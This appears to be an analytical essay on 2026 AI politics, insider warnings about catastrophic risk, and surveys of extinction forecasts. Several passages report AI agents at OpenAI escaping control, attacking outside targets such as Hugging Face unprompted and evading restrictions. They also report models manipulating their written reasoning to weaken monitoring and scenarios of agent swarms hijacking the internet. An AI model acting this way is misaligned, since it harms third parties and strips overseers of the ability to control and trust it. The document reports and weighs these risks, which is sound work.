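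Voters did express a clear view on data centers, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. In South Carolina, the winning Democrat, Annie Andrews, had mocked her opponent as "Data Center Darline". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks this anger helped Democrats win. A September CNN poll, quoted by Rouhandeh (2026) in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found that more than 75 percent of respondents had fears and concerns about the growth of AI. Opposing a nearby data center is different from fearing extinction, though the two can merge. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that people resented AI systems whose makers say they will "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". By his account, the companies' warnings had added to their unpopularity.

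### The government withdraws a model

Five months before the elections, the Trump administration itself had begun to restrict AI models. Trump had planned to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026 but canceled the ceremony. According to PBS, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Sacks and industry leaders had called Trump to object.

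He signed a reduced version on 2 June. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides, after classified tests of a model's hacking abilities, whether it is a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. This is voluntary, and the order says it authorizes no mandatory licensing.

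Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to bar Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government's letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. By the company's account, a demonstration of the jailbreak had uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without one.

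Anthropic did not deny that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release, but it wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said that applying the Fable 5 standard to everyone would halt nearly all new models. Access returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the ban (Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) recounts that in the meantime, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 models to organizations that the government had vetted.

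Commentators with very different politics have concluded that the United States now effectively has a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an involuntary system of approval before release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same view and notes that officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers.

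### Does the administration reject catastrophic risk?

Trump's December order treated regulation as an obstacle to winning the AI race, and Vance has mocked "hand-wringing about safety". But in June their administration shut down a commercial product that, by Anthropic's figures, had hundreds of millions of users. That makes it hard to maintain that the administration sees no serious danger in AI.

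The administration had been feuding with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and a contributor to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the ban was punishment and that officials were not "that seriously spooked by the model". The feud may have made the response harsher, but it doesn't explain the pressure on OpenAI, whose president was helping to pay for the campaign against state regulation.

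A better explanation is that the administration accepts some warnings and rejects others. The June order addresses people who might use AI to break into banks, utilities and government networks, but not AI that escapes its developers' control. SB 53 is broader, covering loss of control as well as attacks. Still, large cyberattacks are among the catastrophes that advocates of caution had warned about since before SB 1047. Officials took this warning seriously once a model was plainly capable of such attacks, which is more consistent with demanding evidence before regulation than with rejecting all catastrophic risk.

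Their reaction to Fable 5, however, did not follow that demand. If Anthropic described the evidence correctly, the Commerce Department recalled a model over a weakness that had led to no known harm. This was the strictest form of the precautionary principle, which the administration's own allies consider immoral. Stratfor warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. Opponents of regulation had always stressed this danger, and Trump had given almost exactly the same reason for canceling the May ceremony.

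Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* finds in these actions a continued preference for broad executive discretion over ordinary rules, not a change of principle. That interpretation fits both the December and June orders. State laws limit companies through published rules that courts can interpret, while an unpublished framework lets officials decide case by case. SB 1047 would have required California's attorney general to go to court to stop a release, whereas the Commerce Department stopped one by sending a letter.

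The federal system leaves companies with worse uncertainty than the state laws they complained about. Developers can learn from the RAISE Act what they must do by January, but they can't look up what would make the federal government withdraw their next model. The federal system also covers only models on their way to outside users. That gap matters to anyone worried about loss of control, because the OpenAI agents that broke out in the summer of 2026 were still inside the company.

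## The September 2026 warnings from inside the AI companies

Outsiders can see little of AI companies' unreleased models, so they depend heavily on what insiders choose to tell them. In one week of September 2026, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic said publicly that their industry was moving too fast to stay safe, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Skeptics answered that the companies were advertising their products or seeking rules that would protect them from competitors.

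### A week of warnings

The first warning came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, in *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September (Pachocki, 2026). He recalled a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague had just become confident that they could train models to reason at length. They spent it wondering how to alert people that machines smarter than humans were coming. He also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026).

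Pachocki's most specific admission was that one method of monitoring models was becoming less useful. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI has relied on reading it for signs of bad intentions. If training never penalizes what a model writes there, the model has no incentive to hide anything. But Pachocki said the reasoning now blends with conversation that the company has to supervise, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people can control AI without aligning it, because monitoring is one of the main tools they count on.

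On the same day, OpenAI published figures on how much AI was contributing to its own research. Its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human researcher worked, up from less than one before June. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, noted that the report sat awkwardly with the chief scientist's hope for a slowdown. The figures are also some of the best evidence for Pachocki's warning about this kind of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, summarizes him as saying that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own as needed, but that only wider measures, including international coordination, could make every developer meet formal safety standards. OpenAI would itself decide when holding back was needed.

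Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of making a model. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly", and that both were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure on it, though he did not call it fake, as *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out. He also thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He suggested that the remedy might have to include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

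Coxon was not an ideal witness. He had joined Anthropic only in July, by one account, and his job was not in alignment. The Wall Street Journal had an interview ready 18 minutes before his first post, so he had planned the publicity. The response of people who still worked at the companies gave his posts weight. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, thinks this response also explains why the posts reached 28 times as many people as a similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. The summer's security incidents probably also helped by making the public more willing to listen.

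Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that "Jacob is correct here" and that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one.

Hubinger's statement about the lack of a plan deserves more trust than the probability, because it describes Hubinger's own work, which few people could know better. The probability is a personal judgment, with all the weaknesses that Narayanan and Kapoor find in such numbers. If the 10 percent were right and the danger were the same each year, it would be about 1 percent a year, roughly ten times the rate implied by Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 over a century.

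### Amodei's reasons and his plan

Amodei published his essay on 12 September and told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He had asked for stricter rules before, but not for a slower pace. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wrote then that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind" the others.

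*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for going further. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Amodei thinks this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is an incident that summer in which a large group of AI agents at OpenAI attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to.

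The evidence for the first reason comes mostly from the companies' own measurements, which count the work AI does, not the progress that results. If OpenAI's agents do 3.1 days of work for every human day, a team produces about four times as much work as its human members would alone. This doesn't show that AI is improving four times as fast, because much of the agents' work may be less valuable than the humans' and experiments still have to wait for chips.

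The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries about a group of agents with the same disregard for instructions but greater abilities. He thinks that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that milder incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

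Few warnings in this debate have so near a date as Amodei's, which covers the year ending in September 2027. If no such attack has happened by then, he may still have been right, because he was describing what agents could do, and companies may improve their controls in the meantime. The damage he describes would be hundreds of times the $500 million that SB 1047 counted as a critical harm, but far short of extinction. He expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without better safeguards, but it takes a further argument, such as the one Yudkowsky and Soares make, to conclude that AI could end humanity as well as cripple the internet.

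His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

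Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Agreements between companies are harder because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need the government's support. The third step depends on China, where officials dismissed American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering.

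None of this made Anthropic slow down in September. Evaluators can verify that a company keeps its promises, but Anthropic had not promised to work at any particular speed. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. That precedent is only partly encouraging. Bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers that METR lacks, yet their presence inside the largest American banks did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

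paddo sets Amodei's proposal beside Coxon's and finds that they agree only about the danger. Coxon thought a temporary ban might be necessary and that a private company should not be making the decision at all. Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he leaves Anthropic in charge of its own pace until someone else can impose one.

### The use of extra time

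Amodei thinks that when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, nobody had a good plan for using the time. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any serious degree, so studying the dangers of advanced AI in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. The models of 2026 can do both, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research, before AI reaches critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

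Bostrom's advice to move quickly toward superintelligence and then pause before deploying it follows the same logic, since researchers learn most from systems like the one they are worried about. Amodei wants to slow down earlier, before anyone has a superintelligence to examine. It is hard to know whether he has chosen the right moment, because someone may argue in 2028 that the models of 2026 were too weak to teach researchers anything important.

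Amodei's dismissal of the 2023 pause also leaves out the letter's policy demands. Besides research, the letter called for new regulators, audits and liability rules, which legislators could have worked on without better models to study. Amodei says that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing". It would have been a good thing in 2023 too, and three years later the federal government's testing framework is still voluntary and unpublished.

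He takes seriously the accelerationists' best argument, that delaying AI would let people die of diseases it could have cured. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. By the earlier break-even calculation, if AI were going to end all death, a two-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points to save more lives than it lost. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate would need the delay to make only a modest cut in that risk, from 10 percent to 8.5.

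### Which danger each side thinks is real

*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that three heads of competing companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, agreed with Amodei within hours. Each had already signed one of the 2023 warnings. Agreeing also committed them to little, because Amodei's limits on speed would bind no company until they bound the others.

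David Sacks, the investor who had advised Trump on AI, would accept restraint only if it was voluntary. That is reasonable for someone who thinks the danger is modest, or that a company's fear of scandal will contain it. Voluntary restraint does not help a company that wants to slow down but expects its competitors to keep going, which was the situation Coxon described.

Others saw slower development as the greater danger. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, continued to argue for faster development. In June 2025 he had complained that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, a view Amodei denied holding. A remark circulated in September 2026 in which Huang supposedly called Coxon's posts "outlandish", but paddo could find no original source for it. Trump continued to dismiss the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

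Some critics agreed that AI companies were dangerous but opposed letting them supervise themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. He concluded that readers should take Amodei "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an engineer who specializes in the safety of critical systems, shared his doubts about self-regulation. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* thought the incidents already on record justified tighter oversight, not panic.

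The political writer Michael Lind and the science writer Philip Ball rejected the claim about extinction itself. So did Pinker in November.

These disagreements matter more for some parts of Amodei's plan than for others. Karpf and Pinker could both support outside evaluation, because an evaluator could catch failures like the one at OpenAI whether or not AI could ever kill everyone. A coordinated slowdown would delay useful products for everybody, so only a large danger would justify it.

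### From September to December

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The federal government had also moved toward Amodei's first step. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump and Xi had agreed to use for AI, "advocated similar steps across the industry". This was a notable change for an administration that had treated Anthropic as an opponent, although the accord only advocated these steps and did not require them.

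Axios reported on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). In internal tests, both companies had found it hard to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

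Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would stop criminals from misusing them, but it would not prevent a model from escaping the company, as the agents at OpenAI had shown. It could also make things worse, because the company would probably use its strongest models for AI research, the work that Amodei most wants to slow, and outsiders would know less about what those models could do. Anthropic accepted part of this objection when it said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

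In his second essay, Amodei turned from voluntary steps to law. He proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. He also proposed that it set speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and to control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. The state laws already cover some of these measures, but no American law yet requires embedded evaluators or limits the speed of AI research.

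The speed limit on self-improvement could appeal to people well outside Amodei's camp, including Narayanan, but it is hard to define. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, so a law would have to specify how much of the remaining work humans must do, and evaluators would need a way to measure it.

Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, and that the right choices could make it "very small". He also thinks that by building carefully and succeeding, Anthropic can start what he calls a race to the top, in which other companies copy its safety practices. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and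 that leading speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that the risk can be made small. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but does not believe that competent management and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. Hubinger's admission supports him, because until someone has a plan for dealing with a risk, it is difficult to know that good choices will make it very small.

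Mowshowitz also doubts the race to the top. Anthropic's example draws competitors into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. If the best practices are still far from adequate, as he believes, the benefit of the first race doesn't outweigh the harm of the second. Amodei would answer that without Anthropic, others would still be racing toward superintelligence, with worse safety practices. Neither can observe a world without Anthropic, but Amodei's concession about speeding up the field means he has to show a net benefit, not just that other companies have copied good ideas.

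Amodei and Mowshowitz mostly agree on legislation. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz endorses both positions and agrees that the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

### Marketing, distraction or capture

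The charge that Anthropic uses fear for profit is older than these essays. In October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of AI, Sacks wrote that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said hurt startups. In September 2026, Trent made the strongest version of the claim that the fear is marketing, writing that Anthropic already had a marketing department called "existential risk". He added that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship and "functions like a moat", meaning a barrier against competitors.

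*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes three motives that critics attribute to the companies. The companies may be advertising their products, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. They may be distracting people from present harms, or they may want rules that let only a few large companies build AI. Alexander thinks all three explanations are clearly false and gives three reasons.

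He points out that experts outside the companies are just as worried. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio has done the same from academia. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. Coxon left Anthropic before his first shares vested. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and is not worried, so people with a financial interest in AI don't always raise alarm about it. These examples show that the companies did not invent the fear, but they don't explain why the companies repeat it.

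Alexander's evidence about Amodei's past bears more directly on that question. In October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei did not work in the technology industry, he debated superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, as recorded in a 62-page transcript. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped to make them cooperate. An adviser he hired that year proposed a coalition of AI labs that would work with an international body. As the adviser remembers it, OpenAI's Greg Brockman kept asking how the company would raise money and win.

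The warnings began eight years before the company did, so they are unlikely to have been a marketing plan. The story about Brockman also suggests that the companies have no single motive. In 2026, Brockman was among the largest donors to the campaign against state AI laws, while his company's chief scientist was asking for international controls. But a person can sincerely fear AI and also prefer the remedy that suits his own company. Amodei's record is good evidence of his beliefs but weaker evidence of why he favors one policy over another.

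Alexander's last reason is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Political events since then support him. Senator Sanders cited the insiders' fears when he announced legislation that could dissolve their companies, and the warnings have probably made AI less popular with voters. But Anthropic still raised about $81 billion on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press, two months after its chief executive called for a slowdown. The warnings plainly didn't ruin the sale, but Anthropic's growth explains investors' interest at least as well as talk of extinction does.

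The capture charge is the hardest to dismiss, because a slowdown could help the leading company. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest competitor. If every company has to work at half speed, the competitor needs six months to catch up, so the lead doubles. If instead no company may exceed Anthropic's current level of ability for a year, the competitor catches up in three months and the lead disappears. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so critics have reason to ask which kind of rule he has in mind.

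Other parts of Amodei's proposals are hard to explain as regulatory capture. A company seeking protection would normally want a federal law that overrides state laws and shields it from lawsuits once it complies, but he opposes both. Sacks's complaint about startups is also weak as applied to SB 53, which Anthropic supported, because the law exempts smaller companies from most of its duties.

Four kinds of evidence could help to separate fear from self-interest:

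| Evidence | Expected from sincere fear | Expected from self-interest | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private statements | At least as alarmed as public ones | Calmer than public ones | Coxon says executives express more fear in private |
| Restraint when competitors don't follow | The company gives up revenue or part of its lead | It waits until everyone has to slow down | Mixed |
| Details of proposed rules | They bind the leader and keep it liable | They protect the leader from competitors and lawsuits | Mostly favors sincerity, but unclear on speed limits |
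| Response to good news about safety | The company relaxes its warnings | The warnings continue while they are useful | Not yet tested |

Private statements may be the most revealing. Lawsuits against tobacco companies produced internal documents showing that executives had known of dangers they publicly denied. AI companies are suspected of the reverse, exaggerating the danger in public, so the damaging discovery would be a memo in which executives laughed at it. But Coxon, a former employee, wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives tone it down for the press "to sound sensible". This is only one person's account, but older records of Amodei's views are consistent with it.

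Anthropic's record on restraint is less flattering. Amodei says the company has given up revenue or much of its lead at many points for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks. In his November essay, Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. This assurance depends on what the company says it believes, not on whether its controls fail, so outsiders have no way to hold it to the promise.

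### Why a bad motive would not make the warnings false

Like the Bootleggers in Andreessen's analogy, AI companies could profit from warning of a real danger. If the warnings turned out to be a sales technique, readers would have to give them less weight. How much less would depend on how often the companies would have issued the warnings anyway.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is extremely dangerous. Suppose also that a sincere insider would warn the public 80 percent of the time if AI were that dangerous, and 20 percent of the time if it were not. A warning from that insider should raise the reader's estimate to about 31 percent. A salesperson would give the same warning in either case, so it should leave the estimate at 10 percent. If the reader can't tell which of the two is speaking and considers them equally likely, the estimate should be about 14 percent.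 Proof that the speaker had a bad motive would return the estimate to 10 percent, not to zero.

Sincerity is also limited evidence that a warning is correct. In 2019, while Amodei led research at OpenAI, the company held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Alexander describes Amodei in those years as anxious to the point of paranoia about releasing the company's work. That makes a cynical motive unlikely, but it also makes a false alarm more likely.

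Some of the evidence does not depend on trusting either kind of speaker. METR investigated the incident at OpenAI, and Hinton and Bengio have no AI company to promote. Readers who ignored every statement by an AI executive would still have to explain the outside experts' worries and what the agents did that summer.

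## What surveys and forecasting studies show about the disagreement

Several insiders have estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Evan Hubinger puts it at more than 10 percent within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete? (2026)* reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50 percent, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. People who volunteer such numbers are probably more worried than most of their colleagues. Surveys also reach researchers who have not spoken publicly, and a few forecasting studies have tried to find out why informed people disagree so much.

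### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The newest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was published in 2026 but uses answers from 2024. Alexander reports that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it just as severely and permanently. He adds that 72 percent wanted safety research to get more priority and that most respondents were academics with no company affiliation.

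The 2023 edition shows best how far wording changes the answers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the results. They invited about 20,000 researchers, of whom around 15 percent replied, and gave different respondents different versions of the question:

| What AI might do | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
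| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the median answer was twice as high when the question named loss of control. Respondents may have found the danger easier to imagine when given a mechanism. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. A speaker can therefore use the same replies to alarm an audience with the 16 percent mean or reassure it with the 5 percent median.

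The new edition may show that concern has grown. If more than half of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, the median was at least double the main 2023 figure of 5 percent. But about 51 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more on one version of the question in 2023, so the comparison is sound only if it uses the same version in both years.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Grace and colleagues also asked how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be, with good outcomes among the choices, which partly tests this objection. On that question, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, compared with 41 to 51 percent on the direct questions. Asking directly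 about extinction seems to raise the answers somewhat, but most of the concern also appears on the broader question.

Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, the average across everyone invited would still be about 2.4 percent, which limits how much the low response rate matters. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a risk of 1 percent would have drastic implications for policy if anyone could establish it. They would reply that averaging thousands of guesses doesn't turn them into evidence about extinction. The survey doesn't resolve that objection, but it can show that the worry is common in the field.

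Researchers give a different impression when they choose the topic themselves. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from the replies that most were not preoccupied with extinction. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction may worry more about disinformation, which is already here. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

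People who choose to attend a discussion of the subject answer very differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before the speakers began. The organizers had adapted the AI Impacts question and added a remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded", which probably raised the answers too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the original AI Impacts question. Their typical answer of about 10 percent adds nothing to the human estimates, because the models probably repeat published polls from their training data.

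Wording has an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI will outperform people. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 AI could, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about machines doing every occupation better and more cheaply, the 50 percent date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), reports that the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

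As for what to do, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier models, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

### Superforecasters against experts

AI researchers know the technology, but few have a record of accurate predictions. Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on questions about politics and economics a year or less ahead, but they lack the researchers' specialist knowledge. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them, with rewards for persuading others.

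The institute's 2023 report on this tournament, "Forecasting Existential Risks", gives these median estimates for the period to 2100. A catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
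| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

These differences affect whether delaying AI would be worthwhile. By the break-even calculation used earlier, if AI were going to end all death, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk is lower than that, so even removing the whole risk wouldn't justify the delay. Using the experts' median, the delay would have to remove about a quarter of the risk.

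Months of argument did little to bring the experts and superforecasters closer to agreement. Each group had a reason to distrust the other. The experts may have chosen their field because they were already worried, and more experts than superforecasters had ties to effective altruism. The superforecasters had earned their reputations on short-term questions, where assuming that little will change is usually right, but that habit could mislead them about a technology without precedent. The experts were also more pessimistic about dangers other than AI, so knowing more about machine learning can't fully explain their higher estimates of AI risk.

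### Eight weeks of argument

The institute next tried to pinpoint the source of the disagreement. In spring 2023 it recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read each other's arguments, talked to experts and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as "Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates".

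During the study, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent. By the end, the participants understood each other's arguments fairly well, so ignorance of the other side's case can't be the main reason they still disagreed.

Both groups thought AI was about 90 percent likely to surpass humans at most cognitive work by the end of the century, but they disagreed about what would happen then. Skeptics generally expected slow change, thought killing everyone would be very difficult, and wanted strong evidence before believing in something that had never happened. The concerned group thought that creating something more capable than humans was dangerous by default, so the burden of proof should fall on anyone who expected it to go well.

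Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known fairly soon and should bring the two groups closer. The best crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But by the study's estimate, learning the answer would close the gap by only about one percentage point out of roughly 20.

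A made-up example shows why a good question may do little to settle the disagreement. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and sees a 30 percent chance that evaluators will find a dangerous ability. The forecaster's estimate would rise to 34 percent if they find it and fall to 14 percent if they don't. A skeptic who starts at 0.1 percent would rise to 1 percent if they find it and barely move if they don't. A positive finding would widen the gap between the two from about 20 points to 33, even though both estimates rose, and a negative finding would narrow it to about 14.

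The AI agents that got out of OpenAI's control in 2026 hacked other companies and evaded restrictions. This came close to what this question describes, but it did not show that an AI could survive on its own while people tried to shut it down. A skeptic might reasonably become more worried about security and still think extinction is very unlikely.

The groups' estimates were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes. Skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The comparison with the estimates for 2100 is imperfect because the outcomes differ. Still, these figures suggest that many skeptics did not think AI was safe but expected the danger to develop slowly, giving people time to respond. News that AI is advancing faster than expected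 should matter a good deal to these skeptics.

### Early forecasts that events have overtaken

AI advanced faster than most participants in the 2022 tournament expected. In July 2025, it reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 2.3 percent that this would happen by 2025, and experts had given 8.6 percent. Across that question and three others about AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent from experts.

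Later forecasts have similar errors. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts were closer but still predicted slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

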